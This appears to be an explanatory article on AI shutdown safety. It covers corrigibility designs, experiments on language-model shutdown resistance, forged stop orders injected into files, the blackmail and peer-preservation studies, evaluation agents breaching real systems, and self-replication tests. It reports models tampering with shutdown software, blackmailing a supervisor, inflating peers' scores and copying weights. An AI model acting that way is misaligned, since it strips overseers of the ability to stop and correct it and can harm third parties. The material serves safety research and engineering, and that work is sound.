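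In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi ranks several safety values above the task reward. One scores +1 if the agent waits for a person's decision and −1 if it acts without waiting or switches itself off. Another scores 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't, which gives the agent a reason to repair a broken switch. A third rewards truthful communication, so that the agent gains nothing by lying to get someone to press the switch. Nayebi proves that an agent following this ranking exactly is corrigible for a single decision in Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game.

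The file-deleting assistant in that game would lose 0.75 points on average if it always had to wait, unless it could tell the user which code it has. Nayebi also shows that being corrigible and benefiting people are logically independent. An agent may obey every command and still do harm, for instance if the person gives bad orders.

Giving a working shutdown button absolute priority over an agent's task causes problems when no action guarantees that the button will work. Suppose a robot could deliver crates all day, leaving a 99.999% chance that the button works, or guard the button and raise the chance to 99.9991%. The robot would always guard the button and never deliver anything. Designers could make it ignore differences as small as 0.001 percentage points, but after 10,000 decisions that each carry a 0.001% risk of breaking the button, the chance that it has broken is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰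 ≈ 9.5%.

Training is another obstacle, because a neural network learns approximate values from examples and may still rank a very valuable task above the stop command. Limiting how much a task can be worth would help. If no task could gain the agent more than 1 point, an ordinary penalty of 3 points for disobedience that is certain would always be enough.

### Agents whose goal is to be off

Designers could make shutdown an agent's goal instead of something it tolerates. In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter described one way to create an agent that heads for a state it cannot leave. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that such an agent shuts down immediately if it can, so it does no useful work.

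As a remedy, Goldstein and Robinson suggest locking the switch in a safe that the agent could open only by breaking a code, and promising to open the safe once the agent has done enough work. An agent that cannot break codes has to do the work to get shut down. If it becomes able to break codes, it opens the safe and switches itself off instead of using this ability against people. The goal of being shut down therefore works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities that does not depend on a person noticing the danger.

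They also argue that shutdown is easier to define than human welfare, for instance as a fall in the agent's use of computing power below a set level. Shutdown is also a goal an agent can finish, because once it has shut down it cannot go on doing anything. An agent told to make 1,000 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may go on counting and making more.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea of an agent whose first goal is to be shut down. The agent runs in a deliberately weak sandbox inside another that is as strong as possible, with the off switch between the two. It pursues its second goal, useful work, only while it cannot reach the switch. Designers would try to make every worrying ability a way out of the inner sandbox. For example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the agent down as soon as anyone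 visits it. An agent that gained open internet access or learned to talk people into doing things for it could then get itself shut down by visiting the page or persuading someone else to.

Soares and colleagues raised the best-known objection, that the agent would manipulate people into stopping it. Suppose each day of running is worth −1 point to the agent and being off is worth 0. If it earns its shutdown by working for five days, its total is −5. If it sends abusive messages to customers and the operators switch it off within the hour, it loses almost nothing.

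Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown. The operators would cut the agent's computing power until it could do almost nothing but was still running. If they kept it in that state for ten days, the agent would lose 10 points by misbehaving, and working would be the better choice. They also think a failure would be fairly safe, because the agent would end up switched off and its designers could try again with a better arrangement.

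Readers who commented on an online draft by Goldstein and Robinson raised a more serious version of the problem. An agent that wants to be switched off may have a reason to cause serious harm instead of only threatening it, because people are more likely to switch off an agent that does more harm. The prospect of shutdown, which discourages most agents from making threats, would encourage this one. One reader proposed that people commit themselves to switching the agent off as soon as it makes a plausible threat, so that it need not carry the threat out. A slow shutdown conflicts with this proposal, because operators would have to leave a dangerous system running, even if at reduced capacity, when cutting the power might be safer.

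The agent may also learn a slightly different goal. If it learns to value pressing the button instead of being off, it may disconnect the button and press it forever. If it counts all its copies as itself, it may try to destroy every computer that could hold one. Conitzer adds that an agent told to complete all its objectives may delay its shutdown until it has finished its second objective, and it may make major changes in the world to do so.

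People create other difficulties. When an agent shuts itself down early, its operators may strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the agent, until it is more dangerous than the sandbox was meant to allow. Conitzer also worries that people might come to depend on an agent for years before it reaches the switch.

Goldstein and Robinson accept that their agent is not fully corrigible. It lets people turn it off, but may resist if they try to remove its goal of being off.

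### What the designs cost in performance

Thorstad argues that some of these designs, such as Thornley's neutral agents, impose a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects 100, while a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 51. If the long run offered a million coins, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time.

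Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not count this loss. It compares what an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length, so both agents get the maximum score. By this measure, the DReST agents in the grid experiments were 11% to 18% more useful than ordinary agents on new grids, perhaps because random choices kept them from learning the training grids too closely. This is good evidence that the training did not make them worse at collecting within a run of a given length, but it does not answer Thorstad. Cullen's group acknowledges that the measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, which it plans to test separately.

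Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he has not paid his taxes. The reasoning fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay for protection and then finds his windscreen smashed. Thornley says the comparison does not hold because the driver would rather pay and keep his windscreen, whereas the neutral agent does not prefer a longer life with more paperclips to a shorter one with fewer. So the agent is not making a mistake by its own standards. But its users may well prefer that it run for longer, and Thorstad objects to their loss.

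Thornley's better reply is that agents in the real world would not choose at random how long to run. He argues that a neutral agent would behave like one that is certain it cannot affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. It could still tidy the shelves in the morning to work faster in the afternoon, but it would not give up anything to run longer. How much usefulness is lost depends on what counts as shutdown. A neutral robot will not make a detour to recharge if a flat battery counts, but it will if only a press of the button counts. In that case the loss may be small, because people who want the robot to run longer can leave it on.

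Goldstein and Robinson agree that a high tax is dangerous in itself, since some firms would avoid it by building agents without the safeguard. They suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development, to test whether the development process is safe, and then giving the deployed agents ordinary goals. This avoids most of the tax, but the deployed agents would lack the tripwire.

Whether any of these drawbacks is worth accepting depends partly on how often agents without these designs would resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks people overestimate how often they would. The table lists what each design would provide if it worked.

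| Design | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Does it cover successors the agent builds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a press | The credit is exactly right and stays right | No |
| Safe interruptibility | The agent does not learn from interruptions to avoid or seek them | A suitable algorithm; temporary interruptions; continued exploration | No |
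| Neutrality about length of life | The agent does not pay to delay or hasten shutdown | Training produces real neutrality; resisting always costs something | No, though the agent would not pay to hide them |
| Absolute priority for the stop command | No gain from the task can outweigh the command | The agent learns the ranking exactly and recognises the command | Only if the top-ranked values also govern what it builds |
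| Shutdown as the goal | The agent switches itself off once it can reach the switch | Every dangerous ability opens a way to the switch; the agent learns the right goal | Uncertain; Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build successors with the same goal, for its own safety |

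## What shutdown tests on current models show

Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether language-model agents let people stop them. Researchers typically give an agent a task, announce a shutdown before the agent has finished, and count how often it prevents, delays or ignores the shutdown. They call this behaviour shutdown resistance, whatever its cause.

### Unfinished maths problems

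The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a US group, who published it in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a small program. Partway through, each model received a message saying that fetching the next problem would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model answered later problems, because it had to interfere with the shutdown to do so.

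Three of the most capable models at the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. The Ukrainian news site Ukranews reports that eight of the thirteen models resisted at least once in 1,000 attempts. That figure would include a model that resisted only once as well as one that resisted 900 times. By that count, the other five models never resisted.

In those runs, nobody had told the models to accept a shutdown. When the researchers added a request to do so to the user's message, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message explained that the request applied even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% only when the message gave the request priority over every other instruction.

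Schlatter and colleagues found that models resisted shutdown more when the request to allow it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts, than when it was in the user's message. OpenAI's o4-mini, for instance, resisted in 23.4% of 1,000 runs with the request in its system prompt. The increase was unexpected because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight. An operator therefore can't assume that a stop rule will be most effective there.

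### A survival drive or unclear instructions?

Some news coverage took these results as a sign that AI systems had begun trying to survive. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reported that models resisted more often when Palisade's researchers told them that, after a shutdown, "you will never run again".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation. A team at the company built a similar test for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The user told the model to solve a set of problems and submit all its answers at the end, but a later message announced a shutdown that would make this impossible. The team suspected that the model could not tell which of the two conflicting instructions took priority, so they varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

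| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it allowed the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace it after its files are wiped | 100% |
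| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than Palisade's results partly because Google DeepMind used a stricter measure. It counted any step other than immediately fetching the next problem as a failure, even if the model only looked at files or tried to submit its answers early. Palisade counted only successful interference.

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which allowed the shutdown in all 500 runs. This is strong evidence that the original instructions caused most of the resistance in this test, but weaker evidence that the resistance has gone. A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs. At that rate, a company that stops agents 100,000 times a year would see 300 failures. Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and expects that resistance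 could return in a suitably modified test.

In December 2025 a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which offers courses in AI safety, repeated both results on o4-mini using Palisade's published code. With Palisade's original wording in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs. The replication is small and covers only one model, but it shows that an outsider could reproduce the effect in a short project and eliminate it by changing the instructions.

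Schlatter and colleagues had also tried clarifying the instructions, but this did not eliminate resistance in every model. Google DeepMind tested their wording in its own version of the experiment and found that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording. The two groups agree on more than the news coverage suggested. A Palisade researcher has replied that the Palisade team never claimed the models had a general motive to survive, and that the team also thinks the models resisted mainly to complete the task. The two groups still disagree about how reassuring this is.

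A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post took very little reassurance from it. In the reader's view, the model recognised that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task and acted accordingly, much as Omohundro had argued agents would. Clear instructions outweighed that reasoning in this case, but staying on is only one of many harmful steps that could help an agent with its task, and nobody can write an instruction against each of them.

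A member of the Google DeepMind team answered this reader by distinguishing a narrow form of the behaviour from a general one. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task the model has been instructed to do. In the general form, training has left the model inclined to keep itself running whatever it is doing. The team member thought the narrow form fully explained the results, although the results did not rule out the general form. The reader thought the distinction was unnecessary, because an agent that reasons this way about one task could do so about any task.

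A model may fail to shut down because its instructions were unclear or because it has a general inclination to resist shutdown. An operator can rewrite unclear instructions, but a general inclination might show up in situations nobody had thought to write instructions for. These experiments can't distinguish these causes, because the model's only known goal came from the prompt. A better test would give a model a goal through training and then ask it to shut down without assigning it a conflicting task.

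Thorstad adds that a single study of one task, like that of Schlatter and colleagues, cannot support broad conclusions. He also attributes the problem largely to Grok 4, and suggests that most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs in which the researchers asked the models to allow shutdown, but less convincing for the runs without that request, where o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. Operators do not always remember to include such a request, and those who forget have probably not planned for a shutdown either.

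### A robot dog and a red button

The maths experiments took place entirely on computers. In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* described a demonstration with a physical machine. A language model had the task of patrolling a room with a robot dog. It received pictures from the dog's camera and sent back movement commands. The room had a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing it would turn the robot off at its next action.

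When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes took steps to prevent the shutdown, such as altering the shutdown software. It did so in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Ten trials are too few to show whether the two rates really differ, because 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced resistance in the simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

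The result reflects the button's design as well as the model's behaviour. The button started a shutdown in software that the model could edit in the short interval before the robot's next action, whereas an emergency stop on a factory robot cuts the motors' power. A robot builder in a hurry could easily make the same mistake, since a button that sends a message is cheaper and simpler to add to a computer-controlled machine than one that breaks a circuit.

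### Interrupting ordinary work

A model may behave unusually in a test where shutdown is the obvious focus. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) instead used recordings of agents doing ordinary programming work. They cut each recording off at a chosen point, added a request to stop, gave the result to a model as if it were the model's own work so far, and recorded its next response.

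The recordings came from three collections. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent repairs faults in real software. In Terminal-Bench 2, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands. SWE-chat contains sessions in which software developers worked with a coding agent. The researchers planned 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 50 recordings from each collection, ten points in each recording and six wordings of the request at each point.

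The model could reply with a command to stop, to postpone the stop, to refuse it, or to check that the request came from its operator. The check relied on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model's instructions included how to recognise the operator's key. If the model issued the command to check, the surrounding software verified the signature and returned the result.

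Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed or refused the stop, or continued its task. Sometimes the model did none of these things but still did not stop, for instance because its reply was empty or gave a command in the wrong format.

| Collection | Stopped | Non-compliant | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 90.3% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
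| SWE-chat | 96.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Non-compliance is the better measure of resistance, since a badly formatted reply is probably a mistake. But both kinds of failure matter to an operator who needs the agent to stop. On Terminal-Bench 2, almost one request in ten did not produce a valid stop.

The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, was non-compliant in 11.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests but only 0.9% of the SWE-bench tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any collection. Grok 4.6 reached at most 0.4%, although Grok 4 had been the hardest model to stop in the maths experiment. The tests differ too much to show how much xAI's models have improved, but they suggest that Grok 4's result is a poor guide to Grok 4.6.

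Wording also affected compliance. In the SWE-chat tests, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop but with only 1.0% of notices that another team had cancelled the task. One of the six wordings told the agent that it had used 95% of its budget of tokens, the small pieces of text providers use to measure a model's work, and that it must stop immediately. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, treated one such order as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

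The researchers used another AI system to sort the explanations that models gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and 22% prioritised finishing the task. On SWE-bench, just over half continued without giving a reason. The reasons the models stated may not be what caused their behaviour.

Some of the apparent resistance looks more like misuse of a command. In nearly half of the non-compliant responses to the plain request in the SWE-chat tests, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing a stop. Confusion about who sent the request does not explain all of the non-compliance either, because 61% of all non-compliant responses in these tests came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine and then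 asked to postpone the stop because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

### Real orders and false ones

An agent that stops whenever it reads an instruction to stop is easy to sabotage. Agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, who can hide commands in them, a technique called prompt injection. To halt the warehouse robot, an attacker could write "Human overseer has requested an emergency halt" on a delivery note. A false stop could leave crates blocking an aisle, or help a burglar if the agent's job were to watch for intruders.

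Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. On each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, they sent each model 300 genuine requests as plain text. Separately, they hid 32 false requests per model in files and database results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results. For genuine requests, it counts every reply that was not a valid stop, including badly formatted ones.

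| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped on a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

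Biyani and colleagues report a bigger difference for some models, such as a rise in non-compliance from 0% to 23% for Fable 5 when the check is removed. But they score the two versions of the test differently. Without the check, every reply that is not a valid stop counts as non-compliant, whereas with the check, replies that neither stop nor continue the work do not count. When the same rule applies to both versions, six of the seven models still fail to stop more often without the check, though the gap is smaller. The seventh, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fails far more often with the check, perhaps because that version requires a more complicated reply.

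Without a check, the models that miss the fewest genuine requests tend to obey the most false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 4% of genuine requests but stopped on 26 of the 32 false ones. Qwen never stopped on a false request but missed almost half of the genuine ones. Which failure is worse depends on how often each kind of request arrives and how much harm each failure does.

Suppose an operator sends ten genuine stop orders a year and attackers plant ten false ones. Each missed order costs £10,000, and each false stop costs £100. On average, a model that behaves like Gemini would miss 0.4 genuine orders and obey 8.1 false ones, costing about £4,800 a year. One that behaves like Qwen would miss 4.75 genuine orders and obey no false ones, costing £47,500. If attackers planted 1,000 false orders a year instead, the Gemini-like model's cost would rise to about £85,000, while the Qwen-like model's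 would stay the same. An agent that works only on its owner's files should therefore stop when in doubt, while one that reads thousands of strangers' emails has more reason to be suspicious of stop orders.

The trade-off is less strict than the table suggests, because all the false requests used the wording about a human overseer, one of the six tested, and models rarely ignored genuine requests with that wording. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each stopped on every genuine request with that wording, about 50 per model, but on only 5 of the 32 false ones. Fable 5 stopped on 96% of the genuine requests and on one false one. These models could evidently tell the two apart fairly well, presumably from where the text appeared, since the genuine requests arrived in a message and the false ones inside a file. A more skilful attacker could make a false request look less out of place, and the researchers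 acknowledge that models might obey it.

Signatures would resolve the trade-off if models always checked them and acted on the result. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in almost every test but confirmed a signature in only 7%. Its operator can therefore stop it very easily, but signatures can't protect it from forged orders when it doesn't check them. Biyani and colleagues tried false requests only in the version without signatures, so the results don't show how many forgeries the check would catch.

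### Realistic tests and contrived ones

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In the maths experiment, Google DeepMind used a model to classify the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after seeing the shutdown message. In 33% of the runs where Gemini did not comply immediately, its reasoning considered whether the message was part of the real puzzle. That share rose to 89% when the instructions had told Gemini in advance to comply, although there were far fewer such runs. In those cases, Gemini may have been trying to solve what it took to be a trick question.

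Biyani and colleagues checked whether their own tests were more realistic by asking two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench transcripts with a shutdown request and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench transcripts. For the developer sessions in SWE-chat, they averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 average for a set of transcripts from real use. By this measure, the developer sessions were hard to distinguish from real work, though the models under test may have detected cues that the other two missed.

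In those sessions, four of the seven models were never non-compliant. This is the best available evidence that leading models usually stop when their operator interrupts an ordinary programming job, provided they have a clear way to do so. The researchers tested only software work, so the evidence does not extend to scientific research, running a business or controlling a robot. They also tested only goals assigned by a user. A model that had picked up a harmful goal in training might resist more, and the researchers suggest testing models deliberately given such goals.

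Another limitation, more important for safety, is that the method measures only what a model does after it receives a request to stop. An agent that talked its operator out of ever making the request would therefore get a perfect score.

The blackmail study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked at that possibility. They gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional company emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. According to Thorstad, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. TRT World reports that models from several other companies behaved similarly. Some blackmail continued even when Anthropic's instructions explicitly warned against harmful conduct. The scenario was artificial, since the researchers supplied both a motive and an unusually convenient means.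 But the study shows that a model with only an email account can try to prevent its shutdown by putting pressure on a person, so an engineer who checks only the switch's wiring would miss this risk.

An agent may also interfere with the shutdown of a different system, which Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) studied in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes models that protected others by inflating their performance scores, tampering with the shutdown mechanism or copying the other model's weights elsewhere, often without an explicit incentive. This would be a problem for companies that use one model to supervise another, because if the supervising model gives a failing system a good score, the people in charge may never learn that they should turn it off. A model that only writes reports could still inflate a score, even without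 access to a shutdown mechanism or weights.

A single case of blackmail in an invented company shows that the behaviour is possible, but researchers chose the situation, and it is hard to know how many others they would have to try before finding one that produced it. The Palisade researcher who replied to Google DeepMind accepts that this matters, and says the team found resistance in about the second setup it tried. The developer sessions give a better idea of how often resistance occurs in everyday use, but they include few situations likely to provoke it. An operator therefore cannot reliably predict cases of blackmail by multiplying the test rate by the number of agents in use, or conclude from a month of programming without resistance that an agent would not resist in a crisis.

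### What the model writes and what the harness does

In all these experiments, the model produced text, and other software determined what the text did. The ShutdownMod tests blocked every task command a model proposed, so a non-compliant response shows only what the model would have tried next. The tests also did not shut down a live process, so a reply containing the stop command shows only that the model wrote it. The blackmail went to a fictional supervisor. In the maths experiment, the software carried out the models' commands inside a closed environment, and the interference worked. In the robot dog experiment, the commands could change the software of a real machine.

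In practice, it matters whether a stop depends on the model's cooperation. If the harness waits for the model to reply with the right command, a refusal, a misunderstanding or a misplaced bracket can keep the agent running. But the operator can write the harness to end the run as soon as a valid stop order arrives, without waiting for the model. The harness can also verify the order's signature itself. If it accepts orders only through a separate channel and only with the right signature, a sentence in a spreadsheet would not count as an order, even if a model would treat it as one.

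Asking the model to stop is still useful because an agent that has warning can finish writing a file, close a database properly or set down a crate. Cutting it off without warning might leave half-completed work that causes trouble later. The operators could treat this like a category 1 stop with a timer. The harness would tell the model to finish, allow it up to ten seconds and then end the run. If the model refused, it would gain at most ten seconds, and the operators would learn something about the model.

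This arrangement requires controls that the agent cannot reach. The maths and robot experiments lacked them, because the models could alter the software that was supposed to stop them. Running the shutdown program on another computer, with credentials withheld from the agent, removes the easiest way to tamper with it. A capable agent might still find those credentials or persuade someone to hand them over, and each account or permission it has for its ordinary work gives it another place to look. Perez, who reviewed about 130 sources on human oversight and related subjects, finds that engineers have made real progress against shutdown resistance but have not produced a robust solution.

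An agent could also use the ten seconds of warning to start a job on another company's computer, where the harness cannot end it.

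## What carries on after the stop, and what can be restarted

An agent can leave behind more than a job on another company's computer. Most leftovers are ordinary results of its work, so even an agent that stops as soon as someone asks will leave them.

### A payment agent halted halfway

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. One Tuesday the agent is working through 40 invoices when an employee notices odd account numbers and ends the run. By then the agent has sent 25 payment instructions to the bank, changed three suppliers' bank details in the company's records, scheduled more payments for Friday, and asked a second agent to settle disputed invoices. Its login session with the bank is also still open.

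Ending the run does not cancel the 25 payments. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, the business has to check whether each one is pending, completed or still possible to stop. In Britain, money sent by Faster Payments usually arrives within seconds, and the company then has to ask for it back. A Bacs payment takes three working days, so there may be time to withdraw it.

The company also can't be sure the number is 25. If the agent sent an instruction and stopped before recording it, its records list only 24, and after a restart it would pay that supplier again. Programmers guard against this by giving each payment a unique reference before sending it, so a bank that receives the same reference twice pays only once. Without such references, someone has to compare the agent's records with the bank's before the agent runs again.

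Correcting the three suppliers' details requires knowing what they were before. Restoring last night's backup would bring them back, but it would also erase everything other people have entered since. A log that records the old value with each change avoids this, provided the agent can't edit it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote, recommends giving agents no write access to logs.

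Even an accurate log may not show which changes were wrong. The same guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The log records these actions as the normal work of a trusted agent. In the supplier example, an employee would probably have to phone the three suppliers and ask for their account numbers.

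Friday's payments depend on a scheduler, a program that starts jobs at set times, usually without checking whether the agent that requested them is still running. Employees have to search the scheduler of every system the agent could use, or make each system check the agent's permission again when a job starts. The second method blocks Friday's payments even if nobody remembers them. Many systems check permission only once, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guidance that an attacker can exploit an old approval nobody has reviewed.

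The second agent carries on too. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that when one agent passes authority to another, the permission should have an expiry time and the system should record who gave it to whom. If each permission lasts 15 minutes and the first agent has to renew it, the second agent loses its authority within 15 minutes of the first one stopping. This works only if no agent can grant a permission that outlasts its own. Otherwise the second agent could give a third a new 15-minute permission just before its own expired, the third could do the same for a fourth, and the work might never end.

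Changing the password may not close the agent's open session at the bank, and the agent may have created new keys that nobody else knows about. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts keys, access grants and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the range of things it could damage if it malfunctioned. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC suggests giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime. It also suggests placing a proxy between the agent and the services it uses. The proxy adds the password or key to each request, so the agent never holds it. The company can then close the proxy to cut the agent off from every service behind it.

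### Preparing for the clean-up

These suggestions come from *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, interim advice that the NCSC published on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. The advice says that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on its agents immediately. Turner adds that, besides stopping the agent's own process, the organisation may have to restrict the agent's network access and cut its link to the computers that run its model.

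Cutting that link helps if the agent has started extra processes that nobody has found, because they need the model to generate new steps. It has no effect on an instruction that has already reached the bank. For instructions like that, the more useful advice is about what the organisation does before anything goes wrong.

*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's four-level scale for an AI agent's network access. An agent on the first level can reach the whole internet. On the second it can reach only approved destinations, on the third only the service that runs its model, and on the fourth nothing outside its sandbox. The NCSC presents the scale as a way to limit harm, but an agent's level also affects how long it takes to clean up after stopping it. Employees can use a second-level agent's approved destinations as a list of places to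 check, but they have no such list for a first-level agent.

Giving each agent its own account helps in the same way, because employees can search each system for everything that account did. If an agent shared an employee's login, they would have to work out which payments were the agent's and which were that person's.

These precautions are also needed for an agent that can only read. Heaton warns that fetching a web page can trigger a confirmation, a password reset or an automatic message to another system. An agent without write permission would still change something if it opened a supplier's "confirm your new bank details" link.

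### A package on 15 computers

In July 2026 Anthropic found that its own tests had left traces on other people's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. One model built a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, a public registry where programmers download code. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry's automatic defences removed it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026).

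Switching off the model would not have withdrawn the package, because the registry was distributing it. Removing the package from the registry prevented new downloads, but copies already installed remain until somebody finds and cleans each affected machine.

That can't happen until somebody knows there is a problem. The earliest of the three incidents took place in April, but Notebookcheck reports that Anthropic discovered it only after it began reading through its records on 23 July. Anthropic notified the testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July, although it had still not reached one organisation when it published its account. The other two organisations had not noticed anything. In one incident the model worked out that its target was real and stopped by itself, but it had already broken into the target's application.

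The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The models lacked some of the safeguards that the public versions have, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday use. But even at that rate, a company that runs agents millions of times a year would have many such cases to investigate, and TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to the recent incidents by warning that detecting them afterwards will not be enough, and that developers need clear plans for responding to unexpected events.

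The NCSC also encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to recognise, for instance by including identifying information in the messages they send. A company that finds a strange package on its computers would then know whom to contact. This works for agents that make mistakes but less well for agents that hide what they are doing.

### Copies and successors

A package only runs the code it contains, but a copy of the model could make new decisions, so researchers test whether an agent could set up a copy without help.

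The UK AI Security Institute built a set of such tests called RepliBench, which Sid Black and colleagues described in 2025. They divided self-replication into four parts. An agent would have to obtain money and computers, get hold of its own weights, start a copy on the new computers, and keep it running there. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups to cover these parts. A typical task might require an agent to rent a computer from a simulated cloud provider or copy a file of weights past simple security.

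The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in nine when only the hardest version of each task was counted. The scoring is generous because it measures the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would score about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). This measure is sensible if an agent can keep trying unnoticed, but not if its first failure sets off an alarm. The models had most trouble with passing identity checks and keeping a copy running reliably.

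In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tasks had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. It cautioned that the models were still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. One reason is that an agent has to complete all four parts. If it had an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). The tasks are also simpler than the real obstacles, and nobody is watching for intruders in the tests.

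Some experiments have reported complete replication. In 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told agents based on two models to replicate themselves. The agent based on Meta's Llama 3.1 started a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and the agent based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in nine of ten. But the weights were already on a computer the agents controlled, and the copies ran there too. The agents did not have to steal anything, pay for anything or evade anyone, the steps that would matter most after a shutdown.

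The 2025 results are probably out of date and understate the current risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that some obstacles the tests only simulate can fail in practice. But an intruder who breaks into a computer may still be unable to run a large model on it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of fast memory, or 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few companies would take long to notice an intruder using that many of their chips.

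These tests measure whether a model can replicate when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted. In the peer-preservation study, some models copied another model's weights without an explicit incentive, though only in an experiment.

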